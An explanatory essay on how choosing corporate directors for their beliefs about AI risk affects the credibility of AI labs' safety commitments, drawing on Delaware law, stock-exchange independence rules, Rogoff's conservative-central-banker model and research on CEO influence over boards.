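# How ideological screening of corporate directors affects the credibility of safety commitments

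## Boards, independence and credible promises

A board of directors holds legal authority over a company's management. Ideological screening means choosing or keeping directors for their beliefs and values, by a stated test or by informal preference. Some companies that build advanced AI have picked directors partly because those directors think the technology is dangerous. Others favour people who want it built fast, or who trust the founder's judgment. These companies also publish safety promises, and how far outsiders should believe those promises depends in part on who sits on the board and how they were chosen.

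Suppose a laboratory has promised never to release an AI model above a certain level of danger. Its newest model is ready, but it exceeded that level in the company's own tests. Fixing it would take six months, and two rivals are perhaps three months from selling something as good. Keeping the promise would lose the company customers and money, and the chief executive has begun to argue that the tests were too strict. The board must decide whether to keep the promise.

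Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already gone through a milder version of this. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, contained a similar promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast", and an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a "voluntary framework", and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

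In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also put off pre-training its next model, the first long stage of building one, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Anthropic had given up its promise to pause nine months earlier, so this is some evidence that its leaders will stop when they think they should, even without a promise. It is much weaker evidence about the laboratory above, where stopping is expensive and the chief executive is against it, because Anthropic's chief executive announced the pause himself and investors seem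 to have liked it.

### What a board does and who chooses it

Most of the relevant law is that of Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the business and affairs of every corporation under the direction of its board. In practice, according to *The Delaware Way*, a summary on the state's website, the board oversees long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives, while some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent. Directors are mostly part-time and do not run the tests or write the code, and they get much of their information from the people they supervise.

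Directors decide by majority vote, and they can delegate most of their powers to a committee, which may have as few as one member. A safety committee with authority over releases could therefore block release of the laboratory's model as validly as the whole board could. But if the committee exists only by the board's resolution, a majority of the board can abolish it with another resolution.

Shareholders elect the directors, usually from candidates nominated by the existing board. Holders of a majority of the shares can also remove a director with or without cause, unless the directors serve staggered terms, in which case the default rule requires cause. The charter, the company's founding document, can also give one class of shares extra votes or its own seats to fill. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Laster (2024) put founder Mark Zuckerberg's holding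 at 13.6% of Meta's equity. His shares carry ten votes each, which is enough for majority control, so one person can decide who sits on the board of a company like that.

The Delaware statute also allows a charter or bylaws to "prescribe other qualifications for directors", without listing what those may be. The wording does not rule out requiring a commitment to safety, or to speed. However, companies do not usually use formal tests of belief. A preference can affect who is chosen much earlier and less visibly, when someone draws up the list of people to approach.

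### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary corporation, directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide. Courts enforce both duties lightly. Under the business judgment rule, they will not second-guess a decision that a majority of directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly.

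Directors' duties protect people outside the company only indirectly. In the Meta case, a shareholder, James McRitchie, argued that directors should manage the company for the good of the whole economy because most investors own shares across the market. The complaint cited internal analyses linking Instagram use to teenagers' mental health problems. Laster dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to people as investors in that one firm. A business can profit from harm that falls on others (an externality) unless another law makes it bear the cost. Laster added that founders who want a different duty can write one into the charter.

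According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), directors of a conventional Delaware corporation may consider other groups' interests only to the extent that doing so benefits stockholders financially. Even so, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) reads the Meta ruling as allowing boards to reduce harm to outsiders but not requiring them to. The laboratory's board could withhold its model on the ground that a disaster would ruin the company, and a court would very probably let that decision stand. If no law forbade the release, the same board could release the model and be about as safe from shareholder lawsuits. Because the law leaves the choice to the directors' judgment, their beliefs matter a great deal.

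A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors often choose their own successors, though the rules vary by state. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Guide for Board Members of Charitable Organizations* (2022) tells directors to treat their duties as owed to the charitable mission as much as to the organisation, and sometimes more. It reminds them that they can dismiss the chief executive and have a right to internal information, and it advises them to recruit people with an interest in the mission and diverse viewpoints. Screening for commitment to the mission is thus ordinary good practice in a charity, so long as the board does not become insular. Enforcement is the weak point, because in most states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2021), only the attorney general has standing to act when charity directors breach their duties.

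The public benefit corporation, or PBC, falls between the two. It is a for-profit form that Delaware created in 2013 and that both Anthropic and OpenAI's business have adopted. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires a PBC's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the charter. A laboratory's charter might name the safe development of AI as that benefit.

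The balancing rule gives directors wide discretion but gives the public little protection. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. They satisfy their duties to stockholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. A large fund could easily meet that threshold. Someone injured by the laboratory's model might have other legal claims, but could not bring this one without becoming a stockholder.

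Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors came only on 29 July 2026. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* describes a private PBC that raised money it needed from two existing investors, on terms that would lift their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had negotiated the deal, alleging that it had not checked the market properly. Directors who sell control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors, even when selling control, must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit. It dismissed the claims. Because the dispute was about financing,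 how a judge would treat a reckless release is still open. But a PBC board that has no conflicts of interest and documents its decisions well seems to have wide freedom to favor either profit or the public benefit.

### Independence as the stock exchanges define it

Companies often answer doubts about their boards by pointing to the number of independent directors, a term with a narrow meaning. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempt those with a controlling shareholder, according to *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a comparison of the exchanges' rules by the law firm Weil.

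On the New York exchange, a director counts as independent only if the board determines that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company. Nasdaq requires that the director have no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. Both exchanges also list ties that disqualify a director automatically. These include having worked for the company within the past three years, having a close relative who was one of its executives in that time, or having received more than $120,000 in pay from it in any twelve months of that period, not counting fees for board service. Further rules cover links to the company's auditor, executives who sit on each other's pay committees, and large payments between the company and the director's own employer. Owning shares, even a lot of them, does not by itself disqualify a director, because in the New York exchange's words "the concern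 is independence from management".

Every item on the list concerns employment, money or family. If a director runs a nonprofit that the company funds, Nasdaq counts large donations as disqualifying payments, while the New York Stock Exchange only requires the company to disclose them. A large grant to an AI safety charity can therefore prevent its head from counting as independent under Nasdaq's rules. Directors' beliefs are not on the list, so they are not disqualified for being convinced that AI will end the world or that the founder is always right.

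The stock exchanges do require members of the audit committee, which oversees the accounts, to be able to understand financial statements, and at least one member to have financial expertise.

The narrow test also matters in court. Once the board of a listed company has found a director independent under the exchange's rules, Delaware law presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and showing that an interested person nominated the director is not enough alone. The statute's list of compromising relationships ends with "other", so a very close friendship might qualify, but sharing someone's opinions about AI is not a relationship.

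### What a selector may be looking for

"Ideology" covers several things that a person choosing directors might want, and they behave differently once the laboratory's model is on the table.

Directors can disagree about values, meaning what ought to count and how much, or about facts, such as the size of a risk. Two directors may agree that the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone cause mass deaths, but disagree about whether avoiding that risk is worth giving up a year's revenue. Another two may care equally about the deaths, but one puts the chance at one in ten and the other at one in a million. New test results ought to bring the second pair closer together, but may do nothing to settle the first pair's disagreement.

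A director who is loyal to the founder may sound cautious while the founder is cautious, then change position when the founder does. That director's vote adds no check when the chief executive wants to ship. Expertise, the ability to read an evaluation and notice what is missing from it, is a skill rather than an ideology, but selectors rarely get it alone. People who have spent years studying catastrophic risks from AI tend to have chosen the work because they already thought the risks were large, so a company that recruits from among them will usually get that belief along with the skill. It is hard to know from outside which of the four qualities a company was selecting for, because a long career in AI safety is consistent with the other three and does not rule out loyalty.

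### When a promise is credible

A commitment is credible if outsiders have reason to expect the company to keep it when doing so becomes costly. The Anthropic board member's phrase about the mast comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he cannot steer towards the Sirens. A company can make a promise believable by removing its option to break it, as Odysseus did, or by giving the decision to people who will want to keep the promise when the time comes. A screened board is supposed to provide such people.

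In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) explain why a company might screen directors for ideology. Directors appointed by investors may not put society first, and there is no good way to pay anyone for benefiting humanity because the goal is too open-ended to measure. The company therefore has to rely on directors' convictions. Fried and Reiter doubt that this works well, because people who answer to nobody may give in to commercial pressure, or may overreach and damage the mission they were guarding.

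A board can enforce the laboratory's safety promise only if it knows that releasing a model would break the promise, is willing to block the release, and has the power to do so.

Directors are informed if they learn before the release that the model crossed the safety threshold. Screening can help if worried directors ask for the raw test results, but it can hurt if they stop checking because they trust a chief executive who shares their worries. Delaware law does little to discourage such trust, since it fully protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports.

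Screening most directly affects directors' willingness to keep a safety commitment, because a director who puts great weight on preventing a catastrophe will accept a larger loss to prevent one. But the same fear can lead a director to favor release. A director who believes that a careless rival is about to take the lead may think it safer to keep the careful company in front, and so support breaking the commitment on safety grounds.

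A board is able to keep a safety commitment only if its decisions hold. Directors' beliefs give them no voting power, and shareholders who can replace the directors can often undo what they did. Screening may help a little by producing a board that stays united through the first week. It may also leave the directors with few allies among investors and staff, as OpenAI's board found in 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive but he returned to the job.

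## The case for choosing directors by belief

Economists call the laboratory's difficulty time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today, but the planner will want to drop it when the time comes to carry it out, even though the planner's goals haven't changed. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a government that understands the economy and wants only what its citizens want can face this problem.

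One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would live somewhere else. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is worth the expense, so a sensible government will do it. People can foresee this, so they build there, and the army engineers then build the levees.

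Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if the policymaker picks the best action in each period, taking past decisions as given and expecting later choices to be made the same way. Such a policy usually turns out worse than one fixed in advance, even though the policymaker in their model weighs the entire future. By the time the policymaker acts, people have already made decisions based on the policy they expected, and the policymaker can no longer influence those decisions.

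A company also gets much of the benefit of a safety promise early. Engineers take jobs because of it, legislators put off new laws, and customers build their products on the company's models. By the time the dangerous model is ready, the company has already had most of those benefits, and keeping the promise is mainly a burden. Anyone who foresees this has reason to trust the promise less from the day the company makes it.

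A government could bind itself with a law instead. In a 1986 paper, *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff doubts that this works well, because nobody drafting a law can foresee every kind of shock, and a vague exception for emergencies invites abuse. A company's written threshold for releasing models has both weaknesses. Reputation is more flexible but fragile, because it depends on what the public expects to happen after a breach, and the public may never settle on an expectation. The remaining option is to choose who makes the decisions.

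### Rogoff's conservative central banker

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, worked out what sort of person that should be when the promise is to keep inflation low. A simplified version of the model needs only two equations. Society's loss is

L = ½[π² + λ(y − k)²]

where π is inflation, y is output measured from its normal level, k is the higher output that society would like, and λ is the weight society puts on output relative to inflation. Output follows

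y = π − πᵉ + ε

where πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they signed their wage contracts, and ε is a random shock that averages zero. Inflation above expectations makes labour cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and output rises.

Workers and firms sign contracts first. Then the shock arrives, and the central banker sees it and chooses π. Taking πᵉ as given, the choice that minimises the loss is

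π = λ(πᵉ + k − ε)/(1 + λ).

Workers and firms know that the banker will reason this way. Averaging over the shock and requiring expectations to be right on average gives πᵉ = λk. Output is then ε/(1 + λ), which averages zero, so society suffers average inflation of λk and gets no extra output for it. The more the central banker cares about jobs, the higher inflation is, with no gain in average employment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) calls this result striking and attributes it entirely to the lack of commitment.

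Now suppose society appoints someone who puts a smaller weight, λ′, on output. Expected inflation falls to λ′k. Output becomes ε/(1 + λ′), so it swings more widely, because the stricter banker does less to cushion shocks. Society still judges the results by its own λ, and if the shocks have variance σ², its loss is smallest where

λ′k² = σ²(λ − λ′)/(1 + λ′)³.

The left side measures the gain from choosing someone slightly stricter, and the right side measures the loss. If the appointee shares society's preferences (λ′ = λ), the loss is zero and the gain is positive, so society does better with someone stricter. If the appointee cares only about inflation (λ′ = 0), the gain is zero and the loss is positive, so society does better with someone a little softer. The best appointee is between these two and places what Rogoff calls a "large, but finite" weight on inflation.

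An illustrative case, with λ, k and σ² all set to 1, gives an idea of the sizes involved.

| Appointee | λ′ | Average inflation | Drop in output after a shock of −1 | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Best choice | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A perfect rule, which nobody could break and which provided for every shock, would cut the loss from 1.25 to 0.75. The best appointee achieves most of that reduction. If the variance of the shocks rises to 10, the best λ′ rises to about 0.68, much closer to society's own preferences. *Optimal Central Bank Conservativeness in an Open Economy* (Eijffinger, Hoeberichts and Schaling, 2000) likewise finds that the appointee should be stricter when surprise inflation is more tempting and when productivity shocks are smaller. *Conservative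 central banks* (Hughes Hallett and Proske, 2018) uses Rogoff's model and puts the best degree of conservatism at almost twice what society would have chosen, and lower in economies with volatile output.

### From a central bank to a safety board

Each term in the model has a rough counterpart at the laboratory.

| Term | At a central bank | On a safety board |
|---|---|---|
| π | Inflation | How far the company relaxes its safety standard |
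| πᵉ | Inflation people expect | Relaxation that staff, legislators and customers expect |
| y and k | Output, and the higher level society wants | Commercial progress, and the higher level the company wants |
| ε | A shock to the economy | An unforeseen event, such as a rival's launch or a faulty test |
| λ | Society's weight on output | The company's weight on commercial progress |
| λ′ | The appointee's smaller weight | A safety-minded director's smaller weight |

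On this reading, if a company puts people with a low λ′ in charge of releases, outsiders expect it to relax its promise by λ′k instead of λk. They trust the promise more, and the company gets more of the benefits of having made it. The chief executive may later complain that the directors are too cautious. Rogoff describes Congress complaining in the same way about a conservative central banker. Congress sincerely wants lower interest rates once wages are fixed, but it reappoints the banker because of the appointment's effect on next year's expectations.

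Rogoff's warning against extreme strictness also applies to the laboratory's board. His example is a country that suddenly needs money for a war but whose central banker refuses to allow any inflation. At the laboratory, the model might have crossed the threshold because it is good at finding software flaws, and hospitals might have come under attack through such flaws at the same time. A board that cared only about the threshold would keep the model from the people trying to repair the hospitals' systems.

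Outsiders cannot observe λ′ directly. The economist Matthew Canzoneri objected to Rogoff's proposal because the public can never be certain what a central banker really wants. Rogoff replied that people reveal a good deal through their careers, friends and past statements, so society can choose from candidates who are more likely than most to be strict. This is an argument for screening directors on public evidence of their beliefs. Outsiders have more evidence about a director who has warned about AI for fifteen years than about one whose views nobody knows, though that director may still be loyal to the founder.

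The analogy fails in several places, some of them important. In Rogoff's model, average output is the same whoever runs the central bank, so strictness does harm only through the handling of shocks. A company loses revenue nearly every time its board blocks a release. Inflation raises output only when it is unexpected, while an unsafe model earns money even if everybody expected its release. The benefits that depend on trust, such as a legislature holding back, do work like expected inflation (πᵉ), but they are only part of what the company stands to gain or lose.

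Shareholders and the public also have a conflict of interest, which Kydland and Prescott deliberately left out by assuming that a government and its citizens want the same things. A company's shareholders can profit from harm to strangers, so they may not want a strict board even when they make the promise. To deal with that conflict, a company needs directors who give harm to strangers its full weight, which makes them stricter than the shareholders but no stricter than society. Rogoff's argument for appointing someone stricter than society applies only to the extent that the company also has a time-inconsistency problem.

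Inflation is also easier to monitor than safety. Statistical agencies publish it regularly, and a central bank that lets it rise can bring it down again. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a release without an accident was safe or lucky, and some accidents would be irreversible. This makes a careless director harder to catch and more dangerous than a careless central banker.

Some economists would rather change the appointee's instructions than look for an unusual person. Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) models an economy where unemployment does not persist from one period to the next. It shows that a central bank with an inflation target below society's preferred rate can remove the inflation bias without responding to shocks as clumsily as Rogoff's strict banker, and so performs better overall. For a company, the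 equivalent would be a demanding written mandate given to directors of ordinary temperament. Herrendorf and Lockwood's *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored* finds that a strict appointee can still help if the instructions cannot cover every circumstance and some of the bias varies with events. This finding seems more relevant here, because instructions for AI releases have to cover dangers that nobody has yet seen. But it supports appointing strict directors in addition to a mandate, not in place of one.

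### Allies, and people who will refuse

Political scientists who study delegation start from the ally principle, the principle that someone who hands over a decision should choose the agent whose goals are closest to their own. An expert who shares your goals will use private knowledge as you would. Ludema and Olofsgard (2008), in *Delegation versus communication in the organization of government*, distinguish delegation meant to make use of an agent's information from delegation meant to solve a commitment problem. In the models they discuss, an adviser with different goals gives noisier advice, so a boss without an ally must choose between deciding on poor information and letting the adviser decide with good information but the wrong aims.

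Whether the principle holds depends on the assumptions made. In *Spatial Models of Delegation*, Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found that a surprising number of results in this literature depend on the assumption that uncertainty does not vary with the policy chosen, and that few depend on people disliking risk. They treat commitment as a separate feature of an institution that affects how delegation works. The principle fails for Rogoff's central banker, because society does better with someone who will refuse what it will later ask for.

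A laboratory founder who is worried about AI may appoint directors who share that worry, either to have allies on the board or to be bound by it. Allies could go along if the founder decides two years later that losing to a rival is the greater danger. Directors chosen to bind the founder need to hold the view the founder held when making the promise, and to keep holding it after the founder has given it up.

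Outsiders should care about how far the directors' views differ from the chief executive's, as well as about the directors' views themselves. A cautious board alongside a cautious chief executive adds little that outsiders can detect until the two disagree. But a difference in views can also leave the board less informed, because people may tell less to directors they expect to say no.

### Who can replace the appointee

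*Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (McCallum, 1995) makes the best-known objection to this argument. McCallum asks how a government that cannot commit itself to low inflation can commit itself to leaving the central bank alone. In his view, contracts between governments and central banks do not remove the motive to break the promise; "they merely relocate it". For a company, the motive moves to whoever can replace the directors.

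*Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) describes the economist Henrik Jensen's mathematical model of this objection. In the model, a government offers its central banker a contract with penalties for inflation, and bears a cost if it later changes the contract. A higher cost reduces the inflation bias, but only an infinite cost eliminates it. With the model's other parameters set to 1, giving the cost of change the same weight as inflation removes 80% of the bias. However, when Jensen let the game repeat indefinitely, so that the government also had a reputation to protect, these costs made the ideal policy harder to sustain, because they reduced the punishment for cheating by more than they reduced the temptation to cheat.

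McCallum and Jensen doubted that a government would enforce the ideal contract, but Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, argues that it would never offer that contract. A government acting on its own incentives would write one that led back to the same inflation, and making the contract harder to revise would only postpone the problem. The proof concerns contracts, but boards could have a similar problem. A company that expects to want a release badly enough could choose directors who sound strict but will not resist it.

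One reply to McCallum, from Alberto Alesina as quoted by Rotondi, is that dismissing a conservative central banker is institutionally harder than breaking a policy announcement. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini added that changing the institution needs to be difficult only while existing wage contracts last. At the laboratory, the equivalent period is the six months it would take to fix the model. Directors whom nobody can remove during that time can keep this particular promise even if shareholders replace them all in the seventh month. Staggered terms would help, because even a founder with a majority of the votes would then normally need cause to remove a director early.

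Other replies look at how many people must agree to undo the delegation. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, argue that political institutions can slow such a change, make it less profitable or prevent it, and cite the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. Rogoff had made a similar point about Congress, where anyone who gains from a central bank decision can use legislative procedures to stall attempts to reverse it. A single controlling shareholder faces no such obstacle unless the company's charter creates one.

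Perino (2008), in *How Delegation Improves Commitment*, grants McCallum's premise. In Perino's model, a government can write either a specific policy or a delegation into law, and reversing either one is exactly as hard as enacting it was. If the best policy is known in advance, McCallum is right and delegation adds nothing. If the best policy depends on facts that emerge later, a delegate who responds to those facts can avoid the worst mistakes of a fixed rule. The government then has more reason to bind itself, so it makes a stronger commitment. This reply suits safety boards well, because the best policy for releasing an AI model depends heavily on facts that emerge later. But it relies on a delegate who is unaffected by the temptation, and such a person may be hard to find.

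The record of central banks gives delegation some support. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences reports that research across countries and over time has backed the idea that delegating policy to them can lower inflation without raising average unemployment. Adam Posen disputed part of this evidence and, in Rotondi's summary, concluded that legal independence is not enough unless a coalition in society, above all the financial community, will defend the central bank. Alesina thought Posen's findings controversial. If Posen is even partly right, this is awkward for companies, because a safety board's most powerful constituency is its investors, who often have the most to lose from a delay.

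McCallum's other objection, in the 1996 conference commentary *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, was that central bankers may not need to be unusually strict. He argues that thoughtful policymakers can see that chasing extra output is futile on average, and can decline to do it. A chief executive could likewise keep a costly promise without a strict board, but outsiders would then have to trust that one person's judgment and hope the person stays.

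### A release decision in numbers

A small example shows what a company gets when it selects for belief. All the figures are illustrative. Releasing the laboratory's model would earn V = 1, in some unit such as a billion dollars. With probability p = 2% it would cause harm to outsiders of D = 100. A director gives that harm a weight w, where 1 means counting it as fully as the company's own money, and votes to stop the release if

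w·p·D > V.

A director with w = 0.2 counts the expected harm as 0.2 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.4, which is less than 1, and so votes to release. A director with w = 1 agrees about the risk but has different values, and so counts the expected harm as 2 and votes to stop.

Another director also has w = 1 but puts the risk at 0.5%. The expected harm is then 0.5, so this director votes to release, despite caring about the victims as much as anyone on the board. If new tests convinced everyone that the risk was 2%, this director would vote to stop. The director with w = 0.2 would still vote to release, and would vote to stop only if the risk seemed higher than 5%. A company that selects directors for compassion, without asking how dangerous they think its models are, may therefore get a board that approves the release.

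Putting too much weight on harm also causes mistakes. With w = 2 and a risk of 0.6%, a director counts an expected harm of 0.6 as 1.2 and blocks a release whose gain is 1.

Competition can reverse the vote of even a very worried director. Suppose that if the laboratory holds back, there is a 60% chance that a rival will release something equally dangerous and cause the same harm. Holding back then prevents only 40% of the expected harm, or 0.8, so the director with w = 1 votes to release, even though the director's values and estimate of the danger have not changed.

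Finally, boards decide by vote, so the effect of replacing one director depends on how the others would vote. Masciandaro (2022), in *Independence, conservatism, and beyond*, notes that committees make monetary policy decisions and that their members' preferences can differ, which a model with a single central banker misses. On a board of five, two directors with w = 1 who vote to stop lose to three with w = 0.2. Adding another director with w = 1 changes the result only if that director replaces one of the three.

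### Why a more willing board can still be weaker

Masciandaro also treats a central bank's independence and its conservatism as distinct, just as a board's ability to enforce a safety promise is distinct from its willingness to do so. The chance that a board enforces the promise is the chance that it is informed, times the chance that it is willing once informed, times the chance that it is able when both hold.

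These illustrative figures compare two boards:

| Board | Informed | Willing | Able | Chance of enforcing the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Screened for safety beliefs | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 0.23 |

The screened board is nearly twice as willing to enforce the promise but is still less likely to do so. The example assumes that screening leaves the board with less information and fewer allies, which need not be true of a real board. Neither board would make the promise very believable, since each would probably fail to enforce it.

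Even perfect willingness would raise the screened board's chance of success only to 0.24, so more screening would not bring it level with the unscreened board. The screened board would overtake the unscreened one if the chance that its decisions hold rose from 0.4 to about 0.64, which stronger protection against removal might achieve. If only its information improved, it would have to be almost perfect, at about 0.95. Smaller improvements in both would also be enough. For example, with information at 0.8 and the chance that its decisions hold at 0.5, the screened board's chance of success would be 0.38.

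The comparison also depends on how much money the release is worth. If it were worth far more, the unscreened board's willingness might fall from 0.5 to 0.3, which would cut its overall chance to 0.22. The screened board would then have a slightly higher chance even without reforms, provided that its own members' willingness did not fall. Screening therefore helps most when the most money is at stake, though that is also when investors will try hardest to replace the directors.

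Multiplying fixed numbers leaves out how people respond to what they expect the board to do. A chief executive who expects the board to block a dangerous model may start work on safeguards a year earlier, and the company may then keep its promise without a board vote. The chief executive could instead spend that year changing who sits on the board.

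## When the chief executive shapes the board

A chief executive who expects the directors to block a release can try to change the board before the vote. Since 2002, stock-exchange rules have kept the chief executives of most listed companies off nominating committees, but a chief executive can still influence who joins the board and who stays. Nearly all the research on this influence covers ordinary listed companies and measures outcomes such as pay and dismissals, not safety. It is still the best available evidence on whether directors will oppose a chief executive who helped choose them.

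### How directors get and keep their seats

In a typical listed company, a nominating committee of independent directors decides what kind of person the board needs, collects names and recommends a candidate. The board then puts its nominees to the shareholders, who almost always elect all of them, as Coles, Daniel and Naveen note in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). Directors are therefore effectively chosen before the election, and the chief executive at least approves the list of nominees.

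A chief executive can influence the choice of a new director through the job description. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategic Director Appointments* (2022) points out that appointing friends and relatives invites scrutiny, while nominating a formally independent outsider with carefully chosen expertise does not. At the laboratory with the dangerous model, the chief executive might argue that the next director should know about sales to large companies. That would be hard to call improper, and it would make the appointment of another safety researcher less likely.

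The chief executive can also suggest new directors. Since 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to disclose who recommended each new independent director. Ferri, Ou and Wang (2025), in *Searching for Directors*, looked for these disclosures for 20,746 directors who joined boards between 2010 and 2019, and found them for only 27%. Among those, search firms had recommended 42%, sitting independent directors 29%, and the chief executive or another executive 20%. The true share for executives is probably higher, because companies seem to disclose less often when the chief executive made the recommendation.

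Chief executives recommended directors more often when they were powerful, for instance when they also chaired the board. Ferri and colleagues found little support for the idea that chief executives simply know better candidates. The people chief executives recommended had no more executive experience than those recommended by independent directors, and had less experience on boards. Once appointed, they drew more protest votes from shareholders, which suggests that they sided with management on governance. The study cannot show that the recommendation caused any of this. Search firms also proposed people with ties to the chief executive. About a quarter of the directors they proposed already had a direct connection to someone on the board, and in 70% of those cases it was to the chief executive.

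In 2011, Hewlett-Packard's nominating committee let the new chief executive, Léo Apotheker, join a special group that looked for directors. The group picked four people with professional ties to him, and investors objected loudly.

Directors who want to stay must also win renomination, which gives them a reason to be careful about what they say. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes a model by Warther in which each director privately learns something about the chief executive's ability. A director who reports bad news risks losing the seat if most of the others disagree. On such a board, several directors may each have doubts about the laboratory's model and wait for someone else to speak first.

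### What success buys

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, explain why directors would let the chief executive they supervise choose new directors. Existing directors and the chief executive bargain, openly or tacitly, over who will fill vacancies. The chief executive's bargaining power depends on how much better he or she seems than any likely successor.

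In the model, the company first does well or badly under its chief executive. The board uses the results to revise its opinion of the chief executive's ability, then either finds a replacement or bargains with the incumbent over pay and the board's membership. Afterwards, the board can make an effort to learn more about the chief executive, and may dismiss him or her if the news is bad. A more independent board is more inclined to make that effort. Chief executives enjoy the job and want to keep it, so they prefer a board that monitors them less closely.

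A chief executive with good results could ask for more pay or a friendlier board. Adams and colleagues explain why the board gives up some of its independence more readily than it raises pay. Directors regard their current level of independence as about right, and a small move away from the best level does almost no harm, whereas each extra dollar of salary costs a full dollar.

As an invented example, suppose that reducing the board's independence by x, on a scale from 0 to 1, costs the company 10x² million dollars and is worth 5x million dollars to the chief executive. To give the chief executive something worth $500,000, the board could raise the salary by $500,000 or reduce its independence by 0.1, which costs the company only $100,000. Each further reduction costs less than an equivalent raise until x reaches 0.25, after which a raise is cheaper.

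The model contains only one such bargain, but the same reasoning could apply to later ones. If the new, friendlier board also thinks its level of independence is about right, it will see little harm in another small concession.

The laboratory's chief executive will have most leverage over appointments after a run of successful products, when investors would be most alarmed to see him or her leave. This timing is bad for a safety promise, because the next release is also likely to be worth the most then. Even an honest and competent board may let this happen, since each concession may be a sensible way to keep someone talented. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* (2017) likewise infers from the model that talented chief executives may end up with less independent boards.

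Tests of the model have had mixed results. Adams and colleagues report that Boone and co-authors found that boards were less independent where chief executives had served longer or owned more shares, as the model predicts, but that Baker and Gompers found no decline with time in office. *CEO-Board Dynamics*, which uses data from 1920 to 2011, finds that independence rises when a new chief executive arrives and then falls over the executive's tenure, faster after good performance, but that the fall is small in economic terms. If Hermalin and Weisbach are right about the direction, most of the change is probably in something other than formal independence.

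### From committee seats to co-option

Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, compared companies by whether the chief executive helped select directors. They counted the chief executive as involved if he or she sat on the nominating committee or the company had no such committee. Companies with an involved chief executive appointed fewer independent outsiders and more "gray" ones, meaning outsiders with conflicts of interest.

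Share prices also reacted less favourably to the appointment of an independent director when the chief executive had been involved. Investors apparently thought that formal independence was worth less if it came with the chief executive's approval. Shivdasani and Yermack found that these directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, which leaves less time for each. The comparison does not establish cause, because companies that let the chief executive choose directors may differ in other ways.

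The old test soon stopped being useful. After the exchanges' 2002 rules required independent nominating committees, the share of companies with an involved chief executive, by this definition, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010, according to Coles and colleagues. They proposed a measure that does not depend on committee membership. A co-opted director is one who joined the board after the current chief executive took office, and

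co-option = co-opted directors ÷ all directors.

They also counted the independent directors who were already there when the chief executive arrived:

non-co-opted independence = independent directors who predate the chief executive ÷ all directors.

Most people in this second group helped hire the chief executive and do not owe their seats to him or her.

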